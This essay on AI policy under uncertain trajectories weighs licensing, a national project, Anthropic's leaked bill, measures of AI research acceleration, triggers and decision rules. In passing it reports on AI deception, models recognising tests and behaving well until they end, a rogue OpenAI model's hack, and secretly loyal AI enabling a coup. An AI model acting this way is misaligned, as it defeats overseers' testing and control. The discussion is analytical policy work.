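Their follow-up, the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), argues that modest licensing requirements would tend to expand. If open models are only months behind, licensing frontier models soon stops keeping dangerous abilities scarce. To keep them scarce, governments would have to decide which models anyone could release, and perhaps restrict paid access to private ones. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters how far they would go, including whether they would require approval for every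 new model or limit the movement of researchers between countries.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons. But if governments could trace nearly all advanced AI chips, as the AI Futures Project thinks, chips could be such a bottleneck for frontier training. Narayanan and Kapoor are right, though, that cheaper training will eventually weaken controls on chips.

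In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software, sought a guaranteed way to read private messages, and investigated a programmer who had released an encryption program. It later gave up most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. This example shows that officials can badly underestimate the ordinary uses of a technology they fear. It is less relevant to a takeoff, because an encryption program could not improve itself or act on its own.

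Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor object to restricting people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This objection also depends on the trajectory, because belief in a takeoff would be harder to reasonably reject if one were visibly under way. By then, though, there might be little time to set up a licensing system.

### What the objection assumes

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would be easier to accept if AI progress stalled, but it could still hold if AI kept improving steadily, as long as people adopted it slowly and kept control of it. Narayanan says in his slides on *AI as Normal Technology* that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". Companies have to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators before a new ability changes much.

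The Knight Institute follow-up makes clear that slow adoption supports only part of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual effects on jobs because adoption is slow. But slow adoption doesn't protect against attackers, who can use a new tool without reorganising anything. The case against restrictions to prevent misuse depends on defenders gaining enough from AI to keep up. If they don't, licensing developers could be worthwhile even if AI progress stalls.

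The other premise is that people can keep AI under control. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations give AI important work only after it has proved reliable at less important tasks. A robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, but its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with more important work. They treat deception by AI as an engineering problem, and expect developers to have an advantage because they can examine a model's internal workings.

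People who expect a takeoff reasonably reply that slow adoption elsewhere need not delay AI research. The laboratory that builds a model is the first to use it, and can apply it to AI research without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it. Research still has to wait for chips and experiments, but METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled suggests that these limits have not stopped research from speeding up.

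*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a post on LessWrong, adds that gradual early effects wouldn't mean that AI will keep resembling earlier technologies. But the post suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right *because* AI is abnormal, since it would be dangerous for the West to slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks. The writer Derek Thompson, by contrast, accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's economic forecast but thinks governments may need to keep some products off the market, because AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee. Views about whether AI is "normal" therefore don't determine views about licensing.

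The objection about control is that testing works only if a system behaves the same way afterwards, and a sufficiently capable one might recognise the test and behave well until it ends. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, and real failures have become more serious since they wrote. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill that would let the government shut down risky models, which followed a hack by a rogue OpenAI model in July. The hack is evidence that a system can cause trouble outside the laboratory before its developer has fixed its faults. It doesn't show that people couldn't regain control, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect some accidents.

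They are also less committed to the reversal than their first statement suggests. Later in the same essay, they argue that restrictions generally make AI more dangerous in the long run, even the kind of AI the restrictions are meant to contain. Developers who distrust their users may let the model make safety decisions itself, and give it more private information to help it decide well. For example, a chatbot might read a user's search history to judge whether a request is malicious. That would give AI systems more autonomy and access, which is what people who fear superintelligence want to avoid. But a licence doesn't have to encourage this, and a regulator could forbid it.

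### Whether one project helps in a takeoff

Forethought assumes that AI far beyond human ability is coming and still concludes, very tentatively, that merging the Western projects would probably do more harm than good. Its main worry is that a merger would concentrate power. A single project would have no Western competitor with similar systems, and so no commercial reason to sell its best ones to anyone else. It would also be closely tied to the president. If someone secretly trained its AI to be loyal to a small group, few outsiders would have the expertise to notice, and the result could be a coup or a permanent dictatorship.

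The government could try to prevent this by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, or by limiting the project's right to make money and lobby. Forethought doubts that such rules would hold, because the project could abandon them once it was powerful enough. By contrast, a company facing competitors has to keep selling good products to survive, whatever its leaders would prefer.

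A merger might also provoke China to combine its own laboratories, try harder to steal American models, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips, any of which could shrink the American lead. Even if the lead grew, a government that had created the project to beat China might find it politically harder to pause. The effect on security is also uncertain, because better protection would keep out terrorists and weaker states, but a single project would be a more tempting target for China, which is among the best equipped to attack it.

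Barnett and Scher are more pessimistic about AI than Forethought, but they don't want a national project either. They compare it with three alternatives. The first is light regulation of private companies, much like today. The second is mutual sabotage, in which countries slow AI down by threatening to disrupt one another's projects. This works only if security is strong enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see what is happening. The third is an internationally agreed halt to development, once countries have built the means to monitor and stop it. The table shows how they rate the risk in each case.

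| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Permanent tyranny or other lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| National project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Two researchers judge that, compared with light regulation, a national project reduces only the risk of misuse, increases the risks of war and lock-in, and leaves the risk of losing control high. They think near-term superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and someone less worried about losing control would see less advantage in a halt. But the two main objections to a national project don't depend on that worry, and Forethought reached similar objections from a less pessimistic starting point.

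A project shared among governments might alarm other countries less than a national one, and Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers how a shared project could work. No single president would control it, but if it had no competitors anywhere, whoever did control it would be even more powerful than someone who controlled a national project.

Neither Forethought nor MIRI compares licensing with a national project under a plateau. A coup would be less of a worry in a plateau, because a national project's AI would not stay far ahead of what others could build. But the project would be a state monopoly, and monopolies tend to produce high prices and slow improvement. It would also leave one organisation, rather than several, looking for a method that ends the plateau. A national project therefore looks harmful in a plateau and doubtful in a takeoff, so the case that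 its effect reverses between the two is weak.

The case for licensing large training runs is stronger. In a takeoff, licensing would let a government stop several companies without creating the monopoly that Forethought fears. In a plateau, it would mostly be a burden, which could fall on more companies over time if the law fixed the compute threshold. If the smallest run that needs a licence costs $100 million today and the price of compute halves every two years, the same run would cost about $6 million after eight years, and a rule written for a few giant companies would cover many ordinary ones. An adjustable threshold would avoid this, but it would also let officials expand their own power.

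### The burden of proof in Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that, under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. The risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

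Bills that would let the government block a model differ in what happens if nobody acts.

| Bill | If nobody acts | To change that |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | The developer can release the model | Commerce must win in court |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | The developer can release the model | A regulator in Commerce can block it |
| MONITOR Act | The developer can't release the model | The developer must get approval |
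| Ban Superintelligence Act | The developer can't work on advanced AI | The developer must get a permit |

The break-even formula shows how the choice of a burden of proof can reflect a forecast of AI progress. If blocking a safe model does as much harm as allowing a dangerous one, a court should block a model when it is more than 50% likely to be dangerous. If allowing a dangerous model is 99 times worse, the court should block it at anything over 1%. Someone who expects AI to level off will usually think the two mistakes are closer to equally harmful, because people can withdraw a harmful product and compensate its victims, which might be impossible in a takeoff.

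Anthropic's draft is closer to the first view. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that the court would not have to defer to Commerce or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how a block might hurt the developer, users and the public, but the draft doesn't require it to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

The word "imminent" also matters. When AI changes slowly, evidence of a danger can accumulate while people use a model. In a takeoff, a model that poses no immediate threat might within weeks help to build one that does, and by the time Commerce could prove that the danger was imminent, it might be too late to act.

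Evaluators would register with Commerce but would need no licence and could certify themselves. The developer could pay them, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects evaluators to compete by offering the easiest audits at the lowest price. Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for competing regulators faces the same difficulty, because competition among regulators is useful only if companies can't choose the most lenient one.

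The draft was surprising because Anthropic expects AI to advance quickly. Its co-founder Jack Clark had recently said that full recursive self-improvement might arrive next year. Yet the draft would never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, and it would override some state laws. Only Congress could strengthen the rules. But Hashim credits it with good provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research.

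Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the company wanted courts to act quickly in emergencies, as they can over workplace or chemical hazards, but also to guard against abuse of the power to halt a model. The damage thresholds came from California law, and Anthropic was willing to reconsider them. It also promised to rewrite the section on state laws.

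Mowshowitz replies that mistakes with frontier AI, unlike the ordinary dangers of a workplace, may be impossible to undo. He thinks Anthropic worries more that the government will misuse the rules against the company than that it will be unable to enforce them. If so, the high burden of proof reflects distrust of officials more than a forecast of slow progress. That distrust would be at least as reasonable in a takeoff, when a president who could block any laboratory at will could choose which company won.

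Mowshowitz would instead let the government block a model first and let the developer quickly challenge the decision in court. He says the government already did something like this to Anthropic's Fable 5, but without a proper procedure, and that doing so damaged relations with American allies. If a court had to confirm or lift each block within two weeks, a mistaken block would do little harm in a plateau. In a takeoff, two weeks might be long enough to prevent a disaster, but the court would still have to judge a danger that nobody had yet seen.

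## Telling which trajectory is under way, and policies triggered by the signs

A government that doesn't know whether AI will level off or accelerate could wait for evidence and then act on it. The obvious place to look is inside the leading laboratories, because AI has to speed up research there before it can cause a software intelligence explosion. By late 2026 the laboratories were publishing figures on this, but most measured how much work AI does rather than progress itself.

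### How much research AI does

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that when the company's agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46% without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Success varied greatly by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). These tasks are not a fair sample of research, because researchers choose what to hand over. They also hand over harder work as agents improve, which holds the success rate down.

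Other figures measure how heavily researchers rely on agents, not how much they gain from them. OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. The median researcher's daily AI use, at list prices, rose from a little over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 by October. People still provided most of the direction. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed a person to step in at least once, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of the agents' output.

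In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the estimate depends on how well an AI can judge who led a piece of research. Even if the ratings are right, the work Claude led may not have produced a quarter of the progress.

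A laboratory could automate all its coding and still need people to decide which experiments to run. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of this kind of judgement at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice of the next step matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) tests the same skill against 24 experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent ran them, so the comparison measured judgement rather than programming. The model used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task, and this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Eight tasks is a small sample,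 but the result matters because a shortage of compute is one of the main reasons to expect slower progress.

### Whether progress itself is faster

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure progress directly. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on unreleased models. Scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method and results.

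The result depends on how METR analyses the data. Its alternative methods give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

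The same data can also fit different explanations. A LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that it fits quite well if Anthropic's Mythos model brought a sudden jump and later progress was 1.63 times as fast as before. The jump might never happen again, whereas the faster pace could lead to further acceleration. METR argues that a jump alone doesn't explain the data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the jump-only explanation is still defensible if one looks only at public models, but not if one includes internal ones. If so, people outside the laboratories may learn of an acceleration late.

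No scale for AI ability has equal steps. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, contrasts this with temperature, where one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat. One more point on an AI index may mean a trivial improvement or a large one, so progress that is twice as fast on the index may not be twice as fast in any other sense. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) instead uses effective compute, which measures how much more compute developers would have needed to match a new model using the old model's algorithms. That unit is clearer, but a government can't use it to tell what the new model can do.

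### Why research can speed up more than progress

Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's working week, and AI makes it ten times as fast. A week's work then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 weeks, so the researcher is only 1.8 times as fast overall. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more and more of researchers' effort, and says progress probably won't keep pace with its figures on code and experiments.

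Limited compute reduces the effect further. Cotra works backwards from METR's estimate to calculate how much faster researchers must be working. If better algorithms and more training compute each provide half of progress, and compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. Cotra's simple model gives the two equal weight, so tripling the pace without extra compute takes nine times (3²) as much work. Easy ideas also run out sooner, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to 10 times.

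On the same assumptions, reaching four times the original pace would require algorithms to improve seven times as fast and researchers to do 49 times as much work, before accounting for easy ideas running out. This is a strong argument that acceleration will become harder to sustain. But AI can add far more work than hiring could, and if models also choose better experiments, as they did in *TasteVal*, the same chips will produce more progress. Cotra thinks a straightforward extrapolation of the acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year.

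Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models speed them up about 12 times, close to Cotra's estimate. Such reports are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. Experiments can also mislead. In February, METR (2026) explained that more developers were refusing to join its study because they didn't want to work without AI. Their absence probably made the measured speed-up too low.

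A different limit comes from the time that experiments take. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models a researcher who tests one idea at a time. Intelligence improves the choice of idea but doesn't shorten the test. With probability *β* the researcher picks a good idea, and otherwise picks at random from a pool in which a share *r* are good. The chance that a test succeeds is

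*β* + (1 − *β*) × *r*

If a tenth of ideas are good, a person with *β* = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, and an AI with *β* = 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time. The AI is 4.8 times as fast as the person, and it can't be more than 9 times as fast, however rare good ideas become.

In Luuk's simulations, even an agent that always chose perfectly took 902 units of time when tests were slow, compared with 9.4 when they were fast. Slow tests are typical of laboratories that work with physical materials, and Luuk accepts that the limit is weaker in purely digital fields. AI research is mostly digital, and a company can run many experiments at once, so the argument is a stronger reason to expect slow progress in drugs or materials than in AI. Power stations and chip factories also take years to build, but a software intelligence explosion would use chips that already exist.

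In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) makes the sceptical case based on real work, comparing benchmark extrapolations with data from inside OpenAI and Google. One extrapolation has the best models completing 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Naam's ratios imply that the equivalent figure is about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. When Naam compares the same models on both measures, the gap is smaller but still 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

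An 80% standard is severe when some requests may be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If one request in ten were impossible, an agent would need to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam's figures are good evidence that current agents are unreliable, but weaker evidence that progress is slow, since OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

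### How well forecasters have done

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. The public and superforecasters, who have strong records on other subjects, made the largest errors. AI experts did better, but all three groups' forecasts were too low, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the total reached $100 billion in July. Todd himself had predicted a top score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, but models reached 94% by September.

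This record is a reason to expect faster progress than most forecasters do, but not necessarily a takeoff. AI improved quickly throughout the period, so anyone who always predicts rapid progress would have scored well, and the record can't show who would notice a stall. Underestimating revenue or a benchmark score is also different from failing to foresee that AI would speed up research. As an example of the second mistake, Mowshowitz cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

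Todd has become more confident that AI progress is accelerating. In the spring, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell, partly because Mythos was a single data point and might have depended on an unusually large increase in compute. By November, Todd was extrapolating from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The share of research Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, which makes this plausible. But if Claude took on the easiest work first, the rest could take much longer.

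### What a plateau would look like

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes five tests of whether AI is developing like earlier technologies:

- whether simple scaling models still predict performance
- whether systems improve themselves without human oversight
- whether audits and similar checks reduce harm
- whether compute, energy and data still limit progress
- whether schools, law and labour markets adapt within years

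These tests are better at distinguishing gradual change from a takeoff than at identifying a plateau. If performance follows the scaling models, AI is still improving. Makrehchi treats sudden failures of those models as a sign of a break with the past, but the models would also fail if progress stopped.

Evidence of a plateau would be stronger if several developers used much more compute and their best internal models barely improved. The tests would need questions that current models can't answer, since a model that already scores 97% has little room to improve. Kinniment and colleagues find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The evidence would also be stronger if success rates like OpenAI's stopped rising across several generations of models on the same mix of tasks. A fall in AI shares or one disappointing release would be much weaker evidence,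 and so would a slowdown during a chip shortage, since progress could speed up again when more chips arrived.

A plateau would probably take about a year to recognise. According to The Next Web, the length of task that AI can reliably complete has been doubling roughly every four months, which is eightfold growth a year. The upper end of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is about twelve times the lower end. That range is wider than a year's growth, so a single estimate could fail to reveal a year without progress. Comparing models on identical tasks would give a clearer answer, because some of the errors would affect both models equally. Even so, a rapid takeoff could finish in less time than it would take to confirm a plateau.

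### Triggers, delays and errors

A trigger-based policy takes effect when a chosen sign crosses a threshold. Its designers have to decide who measures the sign, what happens when it crosses the threshold and what would end the restrictions. They also have to balance the risk of missing a takeoff against the risk of imposing the policy when none is coming. A lower threshold misses fewer takeoffs but causes more false alarms.

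In the earlier example, a pause loses 2 units in a plateau, gains 3 in a takeoff and breaks even at a 40% chance of takeoff. Suppose the pause instead begins only when a trigger goes off, and the trigger detects 80% of takeoffs but also goes off in 10% of plateaus. The average gain in a takeoff falls to 2.4 and the average loss in a plateau to 0.2, so the break-even probability is 0.2/2.6, or about 8%. People who disagree about the likelihood of takeoff may therefore find it easier to agree on a trigger than on an immediate pause. But if the pause comes too late to help, the gain disappears and no probability of takeoff justifies the losses from false alarms.

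If a takeoff lasts six months and a law takes nine months to pass, legislators who start work on the first day of the takeoff will pass the law three months after the takeoff ends. The table assumes that the sign appears on that first day and that an inquiry takes 11 weeks, as METR's did.

| Arrangement | When action begins | Time left in the takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators start drafting at once | Month 9 | None |
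| Legislators wait for an inquiry, then draft | Month 11½ | None |
| The law already exists; an inquiry comes first, then an order that takes a month | Month 3½ | 2½ months |
| The law already exists and developers report continuously; the order takes two weeks | Month ½ | 5½ months |

If the pace of progress doubles every month, more than four-fifths of the takeoff's progress is still to come in the fourth month, so acting then would still cover most of it. Without a law already in place, legislators would need a sign nine months before the takeoff to cover all of it, and such early evidence would be much less reliable. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. A law passed in advance that takes effect only when a trigger is met would be one form of that option.

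Anthropic's safety policy contains a trigger, and the trigger's history shows how slowly a sign can become public. Cotra explains that the threshold is met when capabilities advance, or Anthropic expects them to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to research, and automated research is plausibly the cause. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic publicly described the speed-up in August as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

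METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, after reading METR's assessment, thought the company already had. METR's review came out almost four months after 15 July, and that delay is more than half the length of a six-month takeoff. Anthropic also had to judge whether it had crossed its own threshold, using evidence that outsiders mostly couldn't see.

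OpenAI has shown that a company can act much faster. On 7 August, it restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. But use by other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall, which implies that total use fell by only about 2%. A trigger that restricts one dangerous model can therefore improve security without slowing research much, so a government that wanted a slowdown would also have to restrict how companies used the freed chips.

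### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure. In September, Pachocki had called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

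Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the words that actually come next, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. A lower perplexity is better. Developers can calculate it throughout a training run, so they would know that a model was approaching a limit before the run ended. If they had already agreed what to do next, the response could begin within days.

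Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own perplexity figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate, but raised serious objections. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Kaplan argues that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. A model can learn through reinforcement learning to finish long tasks without getting any better at predicting text, and a trigger based on perplexity would miss that progress. Conversely, if useful abilities plateaued while models kept getting slightly better at predicting text, laboratories would have to produce safeguards for models that were no more dangerous than the last.

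Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A developer might make the tested version of a model worse at predicting ordinary text but just as good at research. Even honest developers would have a reason to switch to methods the limit didn't cover, and Kaplan expects the limit to push them towards more reinforcement learning. The policy could then make the measure it relies on less accurate. This objection doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI.

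Adding a second sign, such as success on private research tasks, would make gaming harder. Suppose each sign misses 20% of takeoffs and gives a false alarm in 10% of plateaus, and their errors are independent. If either sign can trigger the policy, it misses only 4% of takeoffs but gives false alarms in 19% of plateaus. With the pause described above, the break-even probability would rise from about 8% to 12%, because the extra false alarms would do more harm than the extra detections would prevent. For a policy that prevented a much larger loss in a takeoff, the second sign would be worth adding.

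### Which policies can be reversed

A trigger is most useful when a government can change the policy quickly and undo it after a false alarm. The six proposals differ greatly in this respect.

| Proposal | What a government can change later | What it can't easily undo |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Permission for new releases | Models already released |
| Chip export controls | The export rule | Chips already sold, models trained on them, and Chinese factories built in response to controls |
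| Faster construction | Permits and subsidies for new sites | Data centres and chip factories already built |
| Pause | The ban | Lost time, and chips that accumulated meanwhile |
| Training-data licences | Fees and consent rules | Models already trained, and fees already paid |
| Licences or a national project | Licence conditions | Companies that closed, and power concentrated in a merged project |

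Open weights are the clearest case for acting before a sign of acceleration appears. If a developer publishes a model in January and a sign triggers a ban in March, the ban affects only later models. A developer who waits until March can still publish if no sign appears. Users lose a few months of cheap access, which is a small loss if progress stalls for years.

Export rules are easy to change, and the November rule on remote access took effect within days of its announcement, but a quick rule change may not affect AI quickly. In a six-month takeoff, a ban on chip sales would come too late to affect new models, though cutting off access to rented chips could still matter. Relaxing a rule after a false alarm would only partly undo the harm if China had already decided to build its own chip supply.

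Triggers are badly suited to data centre construction, whether the aim is to add capacity or reduce it. New data centres take years to build, and a government that decides it has too many must persuade their owners to leave expensive machines idle.

A trigger can put pauses and licences for large training runs into effect if the law, the inspectors and the means of monitoring chips are ready beforehand. Officials can lift these measures after a false alarm, although they may be reluctant if they fear blame for a later disaster. An expiry date would require officials to justify each extension. Training-data licences are also fairly easy to change while few businesses depend on the payments, but they affect a takeoff too little for a trigger to be much use.

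A national project is much harder to reverse than an ordinary licence. A legislature could order it to split into competing companies once a takeoff seemed unlikely, but by then the project would control the staff, chips and models those companies needed. If the takeoff did happen, the project might be powerful enough to ignore the order.

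## Rules for choosing when the sign depends on the trajectory

A government must choose its policies even if it cannot reliably tell which trajectory AI progress is on, or would find out too late. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such choices. People who agree about what each policy would do can still choose different policies if they follow different rules.

### Three policies on three trajectories

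The payoffs in this table are invented. They measure each policy against doing nothing, which scores zero on every trajectory.

| Policy | Plateau | Steady progress | Rapid takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau bet | 10 | 6 | −30 |
| Takeoff bet | −5 | −5 | 40 |
| Modest policy | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The plateau bet might be the open release of very capable models, the takeoff bet might be an early pause, and the modest policy might be a programme that helps hospitals install software patches faster.

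Under the rule of dominance, a government rejects a policy if another does at least as well on every trajectory and better on at least one. The modest policy does better than inaction on every trajectory, so the government rejects inaction, but the rule doesn't determine which of the three policies to choose. Dominance rarely helps much when a policy's sign reverses, because a policy that does harm on one trajectory can't dominate inaction.

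Suppose instead that the government maximises expected value, and that a plateau and steady progress are equally likely. The plateau bet is then best if the chance of takeoff is below about 13%, the modest policy is best between about 13% and 18%, and the takeoff bet is best above that. Two people who put the chance at 12% and 19% should therefore support opposite bets, though neither could easily show that the other was wrong.

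### Minimax regret

A policy's regret is the gap between its result and that of the best available policy on the same trajectory. In a takeoff, the plateau bet loses 30 and the takeoff bet gains 40, so the plateau bet's regret is 70. Under minimax regret, a government chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regret is 70 for the plateau bet, 37 for the modest policy and 15 for the takeoff bet, so the government chooses the takeoff bet.

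This calculation needs no probabilities, which makes it attractive when people can't agree on any. According to *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of the field, theorists of policy choice use the minimax approach more than any other. It differs from expected value by focusing on the worst case. *Robust Monopoly Regulation* (2019) points out that a regulator who had probabilities and minimised *expected* regret would make the same choice as one who maximised expected payoff.

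Minimax regret ignores probabilities, so it favours the takeoff bet even if the chance of takeoff is one in a million. The choice can also depend on policies that nobody would adopt. Suppose someone proposes a reckless policy that gains 50 in a plateau, gains nothing under steady progress, and loses 100 in a takeoff. The takeoff bet's largest regret rises to 55 and the modest policy's to 47, so the rule now picks the modest policy, even though the reckless policy's own largest regret is 140.

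A government may be able to adopt part of a policy, for instance by applying it to only some companies. If effects are proportional to the share adopted, two-thirds of the takeoff bet plus one-third of the modest policy has a largest regret of about 12, lower than any of the three alone. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives a similar result for treatments that could help or harm. When the evidence doesn't settle which, the minimax-regret rule is to choose at random, with odds that balance the two possible mistakes. If randomising isn't possible, the rule is to treat whenever the largest possible gain exceeds the largest possible loss.

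### Robust decision making

Robust decision making, developed at the American think tank RAND, starts with a proposed policy instead of a forecast. Analysts use computer models to test the policy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for conditions common to its failures, change the policy to deal with them, and test it again.

*Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes a test of climate policies in 1,611 futures. A carbon tax alone did best when climate damage was small and companies readily adopted clean technology. A tax combined with technology subsidies did better in most other conditions, and only slightly worse where the tax alone was best. The researchers then ran a computer search for futures that would contradict their conclusion and found no plausible ones.

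*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends the method for frontier AI. Mengesha argues that planning from a single forecast leads either to gridlock, because people can't agree on the forecast, or to overconfidence, because the plan fails if the forecast is wrong.

For the policies in the table, such testing would mainly help by revealing weaknesses that the three columns don't show, such as a side effect on the chance of takeoff that makes even the modest policy harmful.

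The method is less useful for choosing a single policy, because "robust" can mean several things. If it means never doing harm, only the modest policy passes. If it means staying within 5 units of the best policy's expected value, the modest policy passes for any chance of takeoff up to 29%, and the takeoff bet passes for any chance above 10%. The takeoff bet therefore passes over far more of the range from 0 to 100%, but the modest policy looks better to someone who considers only chances below 25% plausible.

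Choosing which futures to test, and how many of each kind, is partly a judgement about how likely they are. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, raise this worry about the method, which is supposed to work without such judgements. They also ask why uncertainty should lead anyone to settle for a policy that is good enough in many futures, rather than look for the best policy and count robustness as one of its merits.

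### How likely a future is and how much anyone can do in it

People sometimes argue that they should plan for short timelines because their work would matter most there. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates two parts of this argument, the probability of a timeline and its "leverage", which is the impact someone can expect to have if that timeline occurs. The numbers in each column of the payoff table correspond to leverage.

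The note advises researchers and donors rather than governments. It focuses more on timelines than on takeoff speed, comparing futures in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. However, Forethought expects takeoff to be slower on longer timelines.

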